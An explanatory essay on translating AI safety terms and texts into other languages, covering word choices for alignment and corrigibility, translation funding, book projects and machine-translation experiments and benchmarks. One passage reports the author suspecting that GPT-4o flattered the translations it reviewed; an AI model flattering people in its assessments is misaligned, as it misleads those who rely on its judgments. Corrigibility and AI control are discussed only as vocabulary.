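| Russian | *soglasovanie* (Wikipedia) | Coordination or agreement | Getting different parties to approve something |
| Russian | *vyravnivanie* (language model) | Leveling | Flattening or equalizing something |
| Indonesian | *penyelarasan* (Wikipedia) | Bringing into harmony | Making AI fit in with society |
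| Dutch, German | *alignment* | None, for a reader without English | Possibly office jargon for agreeing with colleagues |

None of these inferences is absurd, and some are partly right. *Wychowywanie* describes training quite well, but it also suggests a child with feelings and a parent who loves it. *Zgodność* suggests checking a system against written rules, whereas the problem is largely that developers can't write down everything they want. *Dostosowywanie* is probably the best of the four because it includes the idea of fitting a system to what somebody intends, although a company could also use it for changing the colors of an app.

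In everyday Russian, *soglasovanie* also means sending a document around an office for approval. A reader may therefore imagine people agreeing on rules for AI, which is closer to AI governance than to technical research.

The Russian and Indonesian Wikipedia articles are also titled after the AI control problem, an older name for alignment. Readers may therefore think alignment means containing a hostile system, although researchers treat control as a separate safeguard.

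Chinese writers have mostly settled on *duiqi* for "alignment". The word means lining things up, as with text against a margin. It is as vague as the English word, and staff at Chinese technology companies also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. But because researchers share the term, a student who knows its technical meaning can find most of the Chinese literature with one search. A Polish student has to try several words, and a search for *zgodność* mostly returns results about legal compliance.

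Dutch and German writers often keep the English word "alignment", which lets readers search for English-language research on the topic. Readers can also see that the term has a special meaning, which they might miss with a familiar word like *Ausrichtung* ("orientation"). But the English word gives people who read little English no clue to its meaning. An organizer speaking to Dutch civil servants would have to explain it from scratch, though the same is true in London, where most people associate alignment with car wheels.

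### "Corrigibility" has settled even less

Corrigibility is harder to translate because its technical meaning goes beyond the ordinary one. In everyday use, something is corrigible if it can be corrected. Most translations convey only this meaning and omit the idea that the system doesn't resist correction.

French and Spanish writers can use the related words *corrigibilité* and *corregibilidad*. Both languages also have a common word for "incorrigible", which people use for a child who won't behave or a friend who is always late. This hints to readers that the term is about the system's attitude as well as its errors. German *Korrigierbarkeit* doesn't give this hint, because a typing mistake is *korrigierbar* but an incorrigible person is *unverbesserlich*, from a different root. A German reader may conclude that "corrigible" means programmers can fix the system's bugs, which is true of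 nearly all software.

Russian writers can translate "corrigibility" as *ispravimost*, from the ordinary verb "to correct", or *korrigiruyemost*, from a borrowed root. The first is related to the everyday Russian word for "incorrigible", and the second sounds more technical. Chinese has *ke jiuzheng xing* and *ke xiuzheng xing*, both roughly "the property of being correctable". The verb in the first means to put an error right, and the verb in the second means to revise something, such as a draft. Japanese *shusei kanosei*, "the possibility of correction", uses the same two characters for revising as the second Chinese term.

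None of these translations seems to have official standing in any language. French and Spanish come closest to settled usage because the cognate is the obvious choice. In Chinese and Russian, a careful author has to give the English term in parentheses, and readers who know only one of the two translations may miss work that uses the other.

English speakers have a smaller advantage with "corrigibility" than it might seem, since few of them use "corrigible" and nearly everyone has to learn the technical meaning. But the English word's rarity helps because it prompts readers to look it up, while readers who meet an ordinary word like the German *Korrigierbarkeit* may feel no need to.

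### Who writes the glossaries?

A shared glossary is the obvious remedy, and several exist for AI in general. Concordia AI reports that the Brookings Institution in Washington and a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed parallel glossaries of AI terms in 2024 to help standardize vocabulary across countries. China has had a national standard for AI terminology since 2022. Zhao notes that it contains no widely accepted translation of "AI assurance", meaning the work of testing, auditing and arguing for claims about a system, so even an official list can miss terms researchers need.

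Zhao's glossary has 22 entries, all related to safety, security and assurance. It doesn't include alignment or corrigibility. Zhao also suggests style rules that any translator could use, such as giving the English term in parentheses at first mention and never changing the official name of a law or standard.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would be a good place to standardize translations of these terms, because it is meant for governments in many countries. Its translators do not seem to have published a multilingual glossary. If they did, organizers and other translators could start from the same words, even if some disagreed with the choices.

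A glossary works best for words like "corrigibility", where authors mean the same thing and only need to agree on a translation. It would help less with *anquan*, because American and Chinese officials could both accept "safety" as the translation and still have different lists of risks in mind. The translator would do better to print the list alongside the word, as the CSET translation does by including the standard's appendix.

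A good choice of word also doesn't spread by itself. The Polish effective altruists agreed on a term, but a newcomer who starts with Wikipedia or a government document will learn a different one. The effective altruists could edit the Wikipedia article and write to the ministry at very little cost. Translating whole books and courses costs much more and needs funding.

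## Paying for translation

Advice to wait, as well as cost, held back translations of the field's books and courses. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that most translation should wait. He had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese and had been researching how the movement might grow there. His advice was about effective altruism as a whole, but it also covered texts on AI risk because the same people usually translate both.

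Todd started from what he called lock-in, the tendency of the first public account of an idea to stick. Many people still thought that 80,000 Hours mainly recommended "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate), although it had said many times that other careers usually do more good. Todd wanted other countries to avoid a mistake that English speakers were already stuck with. In China, a bad first impression might also lead to censorship.

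He also thought the ideas were very hard to translate. The first Chinese term for effective altruism used a word for "altruism" that implied great self-sacrifice. The phrase sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One candidate for "existential risk", *shengcun weiji*, differs by one character from *shenghua weiji*, the Chinese title of the video game series *Resident Evil*. The examples needed changing too. Todd suggested quoting Mozi, a Chinese philosopher who argued for "universal concern" around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Advice to donate to charities in Africa made little sense in a country where few people gave money abroad.

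Many of the English texts were also out of date. Todd thought that *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction by the philosopher William MacAskill, focused too much on donations and global health, whereas the movement's leaders had come to care more about careers and catastrophic risks. A translation would have spread views they no longer held.

Finally, he doubted that mass outreach suited such complicated ideas in any language. He reasoned that someone who gives 20% of their income instead of 2%, and gives it ten times as effectively, does a hundred times as much good, so one deeply involved person is worth more than dozens who have read an article. He advised starting with a few people who knew both the movement and the local culture, and building a community of about 100 before writing anything for the public. He considered translation into French relatively safe, but thought Chinese,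 Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

### Objections from organizers

David Moss, who studied local groups, replied that most of this was an argument against publicity rather than translation. He knew group leaders who wanted a few texts in their own language to share with a handful of members, and he doubted that a group could reach 100 people without any such texts. Todd answered that in practice people who translate a book publish it widely. That was probably true of books, but a discussion group can share a translated essay among its members without publicizing it.

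A Czech organizer named Jan objected that waiting also has drawbacks. Todd wanted new groups to build ties with the English-speaking core first, but a trip to a conference in Oxford would have cost Jan more than a month's disposable income from an academic job, even after a large discount. The people able to start a group also had other things to do, and might have given up if told to wait. Jan preferred a very short message in the press and a few translated articles, followed by conferences for the people who responded. Todd pointed out that the Czech group had begun with people who already knew the English material, which was close to what he recommended.

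A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd, but noted that personal outreach in China carried a risk he had overlooked. Missionary friends had told the reader about ten years earlier that police watched their meetings and sometimes harassed them, so recruiting in person might attract more attention than a website. The reader also saw why translation might be unnecessary, since the first recruits would probably be elite students who could read English. (Organizers in Germany and Switzerland sided with Todd because of their own early mistakes.)

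Todd later softened his advice. He wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with cultures closer to Britain's and America's, and that he wished he had stressed the importance of expanding into new languages. He still thought the best way to do this was to build a capable team of native speakers and then invest heavily in it.

### Open Philanthropy's call for translators

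In August 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered to pay for the translations that Todd had wanted to delay. Eli Rose, who worked on its grants for bringing people into the study of catastrophic risks, explained why in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (2022). Rose argued that someone who translates a good essay into French gets a fraction of the original author's impact for much less work, because the essay gains French readers, though probably fewer than it had in English. Translators also know which texts succeeded, so they can pick the best one out of ten or a hundred.

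Rose cautioned that somebody still has to get the translation to readers, who may struggle to act on what they learn because jobs and events are mostly in English-speaking places. But Rose also noted that these readers are less likely to have met the ideas elsewhere, so more of what they go on to do can be credited to the translation.

Open Philanthropy would consider most languages with over five million speakers. Its suggested texts included two AI safety curricula, Robert Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety, and Yudkowsky's essays known as the Sequences. Applicants could translate these themselves or supervise professionals, whom Open Philanthropy would pay by the hour. Rose recommended supervising because one person can check the work of several translators.

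Rose agreed with Todd that some languages required caution for political reasons and that translations work best alongside people working locally, but did not think this justified further delay in French, Spanish or Japanese. They disagreed most clearly about Japanese, which Todd had put among the languages that should wait longest. The call's list of 13 favored languages also included Russian and Arabic but not Chinese, though Rose said the list wasn't meant to rule anything out.

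### Who translates better?

Before the call, an Open Philanthropy intern, Guille Costa, ran a small trial in which professional translators and bilingual members of the movement translated texts into Portuguese. Costa then judged the translations without knowing who had produced each one. The best work from each group was about equally good. Rose warned that this was not much evidence, because the sample was small and there was only one judge.

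Some readers objected to the word "bilingual" in the call's title. One compared hiring bilingual people as translators to hiring a stenographer because they can type. Rose replied that recognizing a good translation is a different skill from producing one, and that the texts had to convey the ideas accurately but didn't need to read as if they had been written in the target language.

A team translating into Russian found that most people did not notice the mistakes in a fluent but inaccurate translation. The best professionals were busy with long contracts for publishing houses, and Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent in a test passage. The team eventually hired two people from the effective altruist and LessWrong communities.

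Costa's trial and the Russian team's experience are compatible. The trial compared the best translations from each group, which is the right comparison for a funder that can identify them. The Russian team had to find good translators among many applicants, and knowing the subject helped. A funder in San Francisco can't check a Vietnamese text itself, so it depends heavily on the first Vietnamese speaker it hires.

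### Forty small grants and a change of plan

Open Philanthropy closed the program in its original form in November 2023, citing its staff's limited capacity. It had made around 40 grants worth about $950,000 in total, or roughly $24,000 each, mostly to people who translated or managed translations part-time in a single language. From then on, it wanted people who would work on translation full-time for at least half a year, hire and pay other translators, check quality and ideally find readers.

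This was close to what Todd had recommended in 2018, though for a different reason. He had told Jan that he would rather fund one or two people full-time in each of a few countries than have many small groups with few resources. The change probably made it harder for newcomers with day jobs to get paid for translating, which had been one of the few ways to earn money in the field from home. It also favored people who could already run an organization.

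Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects* lists a total of about $1,766,000 in grants by April 2025, up from Open Philanthropy's March 2024 figure of $1,545,047. The recipients include effective altruist groups in France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Vietnam, as well as individuals working in 13 languages, which include Hindi, Persian and Serbian but not Chinese.

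Volunteers have translated some material without grants. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* lists volunteer translations of its articles in languages including Norwegian and Korean. These include a Portuguese version of its main article on AI catastrophe and a Spanish version of its guide to careers in technical AI safety. But the Spanish version of its career guide consists of two chapters from the 2017 edition, and 80,000 Hours warns that some translations may not match its current advice. Todd's worry about outdated texts was justified here, although an outdated web page with a warning does less harm than an outdated printed book.

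### Tlön

The most ambitious full-time team is Tlön, a small organization whose director lives in Buenos Aires. In March 2025 it launched Altruismo Eficaz, a Spanish site with over 650,000 translated words, including dozens of well-known essays, the effective altruism movement's introductory handbook and hundreds of short encyclopedia entries. Each essay links to the entries for its main concepts, such as existential risk. This deals with part of the vocabulary problem, because readers get the translated term together with its definition.

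Every page also has an audio version. Tlön tried human narrators, including a popular Argentine voice actor, but decided they were too expensive and took too much effort. It compared five speech services and chose the one that sounded best, although it cost about ten times as much as the runner-up. The runner-up mispronounced some Spanish words. Tlön replaced each English reference with the Spanish edition of the cited work where one existed.

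Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month and to finish new translations within a week of publication in English. That would largely keep translations of new essays from being outdated, though someone would still have to revise the older ones.

According to Tlön, by February 2026 it had sites in Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Turkish, and was preparing others in Arabic, Chinese, French and Serbian. Open Philanthropy had said in 2023 that it received few applications for Japanese and Korean, among other languages. Tlön had also translated online introductions to longtermism and utilitarianism into Spanish, built a database of existing translations, and helped make a Spanish podcast.

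Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, records $653,072 for Tlön to translate and distribute texts on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's list of translation grants doesn't include Tlön, so this is probably additional money, which would bring the total to about $2.4 million. The grant record doesn't break the sum down by language, and Tlön does not seem to publish readership figures, so outsiders can't work out the cost per reader.

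Most of the material on Altruismo Eficaz is about effective altruism in general. In early 2026, when the site had been online for nine months, *Starting a Spanish language AI safety newsletter* (2026) announced a newsletter whose founder had found very little rigorous material on AI safety in Spanish and noted that many foundational texts lacked official translations. This is discouraging for the funder whether or not the founder knew about the site. The founder may not have known about it, which would mean that the translations weren't reaching people who were looking for them, or may have known and found too little there on AI safety.

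### How *The Precipice* became a Czech book

Books take longer to translate than web pages and involve more people. *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, introduces existential risks and includes a chapter on future dangers such as AI. The Czech publisher Argo chose it for a series of popular nonfiction and hired Anna Stadlerova, a literary translator who had just graduated and knew nothing about the field. The work took 20 months.

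| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2021 | Stadlerova translated the book alone |
| September 2021 | Two Czech AI safety researchers commented on the draft, and she revised it |
| September to December 2021 | A language editor compared the draft with the original and proposed changes |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | The publisher typeset the text |
| February 2022 | A reviser looked for remaining errors, and three other people read the book again |
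| April to May 2022 | Argo printed and published it |

Language editors often suggest ten or more changes a page, even to a very good translation. The translator has the final say on each change because she owns the copyright in her text. Someone else then checks the typeset pages for punctuation and printing errors.

None of these steps would catch a fluent sentence that gets the science wrong, so Argo had asked Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Oxford, to read the draft. The long scientific explanations caused Stadlerova less trouble than one might expect, because she researched them or asked someone to explain. Her mistakes tended to be in the poetic passages, where a slightly wrong verb or adjective showed that she didn't know the subject well. She also found three errors in the English original, which Ord confirmed.

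She later recommended that specialists answer questions while the translator is still writing, because busy researchers take a long time to get to a finished manuscript, and the translator then has to rewrite long passages. She also wished she had kept a glossary. When a member of the Czech effective altruism association asked how she had translated a particular term, she realized that a list of her choices would have helped everyone who wrote about the subject in Czech afterward.

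Todd similarly said in 2018 that a professional translator needed to work with someone who understood the movement's ideas. Many volunteer projects can't afford both. Stadlerova thought that a book translated by an expert without literary training would read badly, and that a renowned publisher attracts readers who buy a book because they trust its series. She acknowledged that her profession might bias her on this.

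### Two recent works about superintelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an AI system far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. Before it came out in English, publishers had arranged editions in eight languages: Bulgarian, Dutch, Italian, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. The Spanish edition, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, appeared on March 4, 2026, about six months after the original. French and German were not among the eight, though Yudkowsky and Soares expected more publishers to wait until they had seen the English edition.

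Publishers pay to translate the book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors work, had to arrange translation of the online supplements, which total between 150,000 and 300,000 words. It looked for professional translators and fluent second readers, and offered to pay them. It refused to rely on unchecked machine translation because it didn't want to send thousands of readers to hundreds of pages it couldn't verify. Publishers wouldn't print codes linking to an English website in foreign editions, so those in languages without translated supplements would have fewer links to the site.

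One reader asked why anyone would translate into Dutch, since nearly every educated Dutch person reads English well. Another replied that many of them still find reading a whole book in English a chore. The institute said it would probably drop Dutch and Bulgarian first if it had to cut languages. Tlön took on the Italian, Russian and Spanish appendices, which were still in preparation in February 2026.

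*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, is a free web page, so it doesn't need a publisher. It has circulated fairly freely in China despite its politically sensitive content. Tlön was preparing Spanish, French and Italian versions in early 2026, almost a year after the original appeared. This delay matters more for a forecast than for a philosophy book, because events can make a forecast out of date before the translation appears.

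### Has translation brought anyone into research?

No study seems to have counted the people who entered AI safety research after reading a translated text. A reader of the 2022 call suggested delaying funding for a few randomly chosen languages by a year or two to measure the program's effect. Rose declined because there were too few languages, they differed in too many other ways, and delay would have had significant drawbacks. The statistical objection is sound, since with 13 languages, one energetic organizer in Seoul could outweigh any effect of the translations. But Rose also expected to learn about the grants' effects in other ways, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published what it learned.

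The available accounts are mostly lukewarm:

- A Brazilian in the movement reported that most Brazilian members they knew had found it through English sources, often while studying abroad. The Portuguese texts had been useful afterward, in helping these people connect.
- Someone who spent more than a year translating Yudkowsky's essays called the result useless. Most of the readers who praised it, the translator thought, enjoyed the feeling of insight and had little interest in practicing rationality. The translator's advice was to put a few articles online first and watch the reaction.
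- The German project described in *Translating EA online content* (2022) found that having good texts at hand made it much easier to approach people and start discussions. Its organizer thought it likely that people engage more with texts in their native language, but wanted more evidence.

It is also hard to judge readership from online responses. The EA Forum's *Translation* page lists dozens of Italian and Japanese translations by national groups, and nearly all have no comments and fewer than five points. But an English-language forum is a poor place to look for Italian readers, and the groups also have their own websites.

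Stadlerova is the best-documented convert. She had wanted to translate fiction and took the job mainly to start working with Argo, but the book interested her. She contacted the Czech association after finishing it and within about a year was working there part-time. Translating a book for five months engages someone much more deeply than reading it, so her case supports Todd's emphasis on a few highly involved people more than it supports judging a translation by copies sold.

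But text can bring people in. In the 2015 survey of effective altruists described earlier, more people had discovered the movement through LessWrong than through personal contacts. In the more recent survey Todd relied on, personal referral was the most common route. Both surveys covered a mostly English-speaking movement, and neither shows what would happen in a country with no such website in the local language.

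Even a successful translation helps only with the first stage of entering the field. A student in Hanoi who reads about alignment in Vietnamese can decide whether the subject interests them without spending weeks on difficult English. But the research papers, the fellowship applications and most of the jobs are still in English, as Rose acknowledged in the original call. Translation may therefore do more for people who don't need a job in the field and wouldn't appear in a count of new researchers, such as a Czech civil servant who reads *The Precipice* before working on AI policy, or a Spanish voter who reads Yudkowsky and Soares.

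For researchers, a partial answer would be easy to get. MATS, which already breaks down its outcomes by gender and race, could ask applicants what language they first read about AI safety in, and compare the answers for languages with and without paid translations. The comparison would be noisy, which was also Rose's objection to the randomized test, but it would at least show whether any applicants had started with a translated text.

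## Machine translation of one essay into 17 languages

A language model can translate a long essay within hours for a few dollars, including into languages that no funder has paid for. The LessWrong post *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes an early attempt to translate *Keep the Future Human* into 17 languages using Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The jargon-heavy essay, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

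The author picked languages from countries that might influence how AI develops: those that matter to the supply of computer chips, members of the 2026 UN Security Council, and NATO's biggest military spenders. The list included Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic but also Danish and Latvian. The author spoke fluent Dutch and could partly read Spanish, but could not check the other translations.

### How the pipeline worked

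Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote a program that followed the same steps for each language:

1. Claude read the whole essay and wrote a short summary and a glossary of important terms with their translations.
2. Claude translated the essay one chapter at a time, using the same summary and glossary for every chapter.
3. The program joined the translated chapters into one document.

The glossary was meant to keep vocabulary consistent, since a model that translates each chapter separately may use a different word for "alignment" each time. It only partly worked. The Danish version still switched between the English word and a Danish one. The Polish glossary listed the word that Polish effective altruists had settled on, but only as a second choice, and the translation never used it.

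The author adjusted the instructions until the Dutch translation improved and hoped the other languages would improve too. Splitting the essay into chapters may have been unnecessary, because Claude could probably have read the whole text at once.

### An acronym, some idioms and a diagram

Aguirre's essay redefines AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy, generality and intelligence. The initials still match in French (*autonomie*, *généralité*, *intelligence*). In Polish, "generality" is *ogólność*, so the letters become A-O-I, and Claude's Dutch phrase for it, *algemene toepasbaarheid*, gives A-A-I. Claude mostly kept "AGI", reasoning that readers everywhere know it, but the Polish definition then no longer matched the abbreviation. A human translator would have the same problem and might keep the English words in brackets or rewrite the passage.

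The author also tried to translate one diagram into Dutch. Claude's version had mostly correct text, but in the wrong places. OpenAI's GPT-4o made an image that looked excellent at first glance but had spelling and grammar mistakes. Both used *generaliteit*, an unnatural word that at least starts with a G. The author gave up and left the diagrams in English.

Friends of the author read some of the translations:

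- **Polish:** Pretty good and quite readable, with some odd phrases. Claude translated the essay's image of closing the gates to AGI as closing them "before" or "for" AGI.
- **French:** The content was all there, but the text was unpleasant to read and somewhat soulless. The reader expected to recognize it as AI translation in a blind test.
- **Greek:** Accurate word by word, but not how a Greek person would write. Claude had translated idioms literally.
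- **Dutch** (the author's own verdict): Fine but clunky, and too close to the English wording.

One reader per language is very little evidence, and the post reports no reader's assessment for the other 13 languages. The author had GPT-4o review those translations. GPT-4o always found something to improve and then described them as mostly fine, which the author suspected was flattery.

### Tokens and the bill

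Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of characters. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in another language may take several. AI companies charge by the token, so the same text costs more to process in some languages than in others.

The author published the token counts for the first chapter in all 17 languages. The costs below are based on Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4, which was $15 per million output tokens. The author had set a limit of about 16,000 output tokens per chapter. The last column estimates how long an English chapter could be before its translation exceeded that limit, assuming that the ratio from the first chapter holds for the rest.

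| Language | Tokens in chapter 1 | Compared with English | Cost of writing chapter 1 | Longest English chapter that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 1,051 | 1.0 | | |
| Spanish | 1,464 | 1.4 | 2.2 cents | 11,500 tokens |
| Polish | 1,707 | 1.6 | 2.6 cents | 9,900 tokens |
| Korean | 2,352 | 2.2 | 3.5 cents | 7,100 tokens |
| Greek | 3,309 | 3.1 | 5.0 cents | 5,100 tokens |

Translating the essay into Greek cost more than twice as much as translating it into Spanish, but the difference was under three cents. The output limit mattered more because it cut off several translations partway through a chapter, and someone who couldn't read the language might not have noticed. Raising the limit fixes this.

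The author guessed that a language needs fewer tokens when the model's training data contained more of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Latvian, with under two million speakers, needed 1,980 tokens, far fewer than Greek or Arabic (2,541). Latvian's Latin alphabet probably helped. The author also wondered whether high token counts make translations worse. The four verdicts show no such pattern, since the Dutch version was also clunky and needed only 1,516 tokens.

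Writing the first chapter in all 17 languages took 32,511 tokens, or about 49 cents. The whole experiment, including the programming, cost roughly $45, or about $2.65 per language.

### Translation quality in 2026

Claude Sonnet 4 is now several generations old, and the field was changing quickly even before the experiment. Language models had lagged behind specialized translation systems in low-resource languages (those with little digital text for training), but *From LLM to NMT* (2024) found that, when translating into English, Claude 3 Opus beat strong systems such as Google Translate on a quarter of the language pairs tested.

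The Chinese company Tencent published a much broader comparison in November 2026 in *Hy-MT3*, a report on its own translation models. Two AI judges compared each translation with a human one and scored it from 0 to 100. The scores below are for translation between English and other languages.

| System | Main set of 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
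| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Hy-MT3 (largest version) | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (a small open model) | 88.3 | 68.4 |

The best models now translate into lower-resource languages nearly as well as into the main ones, but cheaper tools still lose a lot of quality. A reader's access to a good model may therefore matter more than the language they read.

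On 5,000 real-world texts, the largest version of Hy-MT3 had an average score of 91.3, but the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of its outputs, down from 56.0% for its predecessor, and an omission or addition in 5.5%. The judges are also imperfect. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the systems being ranked, and it came first overall when it could reason before answering. A different AI judge put Claude Opus 5.5 first.

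Text in images remains difficult to translate. In another of Tencent's tests, a program read the words in a picture and a language model translated them without seeing the picture. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 out of 100 and Hy-MT3 scored 46. This is partly because the program misreads words, and a model that sees the image itself might do better. But a person probably still needs to check diagrams like Aguirre's.

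### Technical papers

Kleidermacher and Zou (2026), in *Science Across Languages*, had GPT-4o translate six scientific papers into 28 languages. For each paper, the model wrote 50 multiple-choice questions from the English original, then answered them using only the translation. The average score was 95.9%, ranging from 91.7% in Tamil to 98.0% in Swedish. The model scored 97.3% with the English originals, so the translations lost very little of the content.

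This test measures whether a translation keeps the facts, so a clumsy translation can pass it. Google Translate scored 95.8%, almost the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o translated the papers and both wrote and answered the questions, and human readers might find the text harder to follow.

Kleidermacher and Zou also translated papers by 15 researchers into the researchers' native languages. A third of the researchers thought the model had translated too many technical terms and would rather have kept them in English. Giving the model an example translation edited by a scientist helped it follow such preferences. AI safety readers may well prefer to keep "corrigibility" in English too, and a glossary could mark which terms to leave untranslated.

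### Sentences that still defeat the models

Most translation tests are now too easy to tell strong models apart. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that people could translate but most leading models could not. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but all the models shown used the usual Czech word for "nurse", which is feminine. Each example comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy.

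On a subset of 911 examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules for about 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol for about 32% and Google Translate for under 2%. These figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, because contributors chose the examples for their difficulty. Newer models may score higher.

When the models saw the rules before translating, their average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some rules practically give the answer away, but the models could clearly produce most of the right translations once someone had pointed out the traps. When they had to guess the traps themselves, their pass rate was only 12.9%.

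This fits the acronym in Aguirre's essay. Claude might have found a decent solution in Polish if the instructions had said that the three initials had to spell AGI, but the author only discovered the problem afterward. Mercedes Rego Perlas, a linguistics professor in Buenos Aires, noticed something similar in 2023 when she helped the Harvard Library Innovation Lab with a Spanish version of a talk. When a term had no good equivalent, such as "loss leader", the AI produced nonsense, whereas a human translator would have asked what the speaker meant.

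Asking another AI to check the result doesn't solve this. Zouhar and colleagues had six AI judges score the translations without seeing the rules, and all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's work above the human translations, but people who knew both languages preferred the human ones. GPT-4o's favorable assessment of the 17 translations is therefore weak evidence of their quality.

The speaker from Harvard checked Spanish slides by having the AI translate them back into English. This catches obvious errors but can miss subtler ones. For "patron", meaning a library user, the AI used *mecenas*, which means a patron of the arts and would probably be translated back as "patron".

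### How much checking costs

Zouhar and colleagues paid about 20 cents per thousand translations of examples that averaged 19 words. At that rate, translating the longest version of the online supplements to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is 300,000 words, would cost about $3 per language. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to read the translation once, so checking now accounts for nearly all the cost of a reliable translation.

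An organization can reduce that cost by checking only what matters most. Willison (2025) describes a more careful method, in which a translator tells several models who the audience is and how the text will be used, picks the best passages from each and finishes with an AI's help. This method suits an introductory essay that thousands of people will read, but an unchecked translation is probably good enough for a forum comment.

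### Who uses machine translation

Few AI safety organizations say publicly how they use machine translation. An exception is PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. According to the public notes on its website's code, language models can automatically generate versions of its pages for other countries, and anyone who substantially changes prominent text should consider checking those versions too. A Spanish site uses the same system.

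Rose Reader's *Democratising access to the world's best ideas* describes a volunteer project that translates essays about AI with GPT-5.2 and has people review the translations. The project offers Matt Shumer's February 2026 essay *Something Big Is Happening* in 13 languages, including the English original. Two of them, Iban and Kadazan Dusun, are spoken mainly on Borneo, and Open Philanthropy's translation grants did not cover them.

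The main forums have done less. Pham (2024), in *In favor of an AI-powered translation button on the EA Forum*, asked for one-click translation of any post. A reader replied that Chrome already does this, and Pham answered that its translations were usually bad, particularly in French. The forum doesn't appear to have added a button. Better browser translation has made a button less necessary for reading, but a search in Vietnamese is unlikely to find a post published only in English.

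Live interpretation is more common at large general events. Interprefy, which sells the service, provided live captions and remote interpretation into Mandarin and International Sign at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 (Interprefy, 2026). AI safety conferences do not seem to have announced anything similar.

### Reading is easier than being heard

Cheap machine translation mostly solves the problem of reading English-language research. A student in Athens can now read nearly any English essay on alignment in Greek on the day it appears, and ask a model to explain the awkward parts. Tlön's one-week target for new translations, described earlier, is slower, but its translations should be more reliable.

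For people who write in other languages to be heard, their writing must also be translated into English, and English-speaking readers have to see the translation without making an effort. The forum software company Discourse does this on its own support forum. According to Discourse (2026), a German post appears in English to English readers, with only a small icon marking it as a translation, and the replies appear in German to its author. Public posts in languages other than English rose from at most about 15 a month in early 2023 to 169 in April 2026. Of the 371 discussions that people started in those languages since January 2023, 93% got a reply, compared with 89% of those in English.

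This evidence comes from a company describing its own product, and the 169 posts are a small fraction of the forum's total. Support questions are also easy to answer on their merits, since someone asking how to set up a login just needs a working answer. Someone proposing a new approach to corrigibility needs readers to spend an hour on an unfamiliar argument by a stranger. Translation mistakes can also do more harm in research. Discourse's software translated the title of a Chinese post about an internet outage as "They all exploded when I woke up." This was funny on a support forum, but an AI safety post with a title like that might get no readers.

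The rules of LessWrong and the EA Forum are also meant to let readers know when a model has written the words, whereas Discourse is designed to make translation invisible. A forum could satisfy both aims by showing the translation by default and labeling it as a translation instead of as AI writing.

Translation helps even less when someone needs to become known. Altair found it easier to vet people he already knew. He would learn more from a fluent translated application than from one in broken English, but he still wouldn't know the applicant.

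A translated essay also keeps its author's starting point. PauseAI's notes distinguish translation from localization, which adapts a text to local conventions and cultural context. A model can replace an American example with a Greek one in seconds, but someone who knows Greek politics still has to decide whether the argument should begin with the same worry. An essay that a Greek lawyer wrote for Greek readers would begin with a different one, and machine translation can put that essay into English just as cheaply. The German news site heise online already translates its own journalism into English this way. Its *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared first in German and then in an English version that an editor had checked.

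## Courses, podcasts and video channels outside English

Machine translation helps people who already want to read about AI safety. Someone who has never heard of alignment won't go looking for an English essay to translate, so they are more likely to learn about it from a class, a podcast or a video in their own language. People in several countries have set up such courses and channels. Most of the courses use English for at least part of the teaching. The organizers publish much more about how many people they reach than about what those people do next.

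### A textbook written in Paris, in English

France has some of the best-documented examples. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, French Center for AI Safety) opened in Paris in March 2024. CeSIA says its course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two leading French universities, is the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. Recordings are on YouTube, and CeSIA apologized for their being in French when it announced its launch on LessWrong.

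The AI Safety Atlas, the textbook that grew out of the course, is in English. It has more than 600 pages in nine chapters, covering risks, governance and technical problems such as interpretability. CeSIA does not explain the choice of language, but the reason may be the book's readership. According to AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* page, about 150 university students and more than 550 people in other training programs use the book each year, and only about 100 of them are on the two French university courses. The rest include students in Vancouver and members of an online program, AI Safety Collab, who would have had little use for a French edition.

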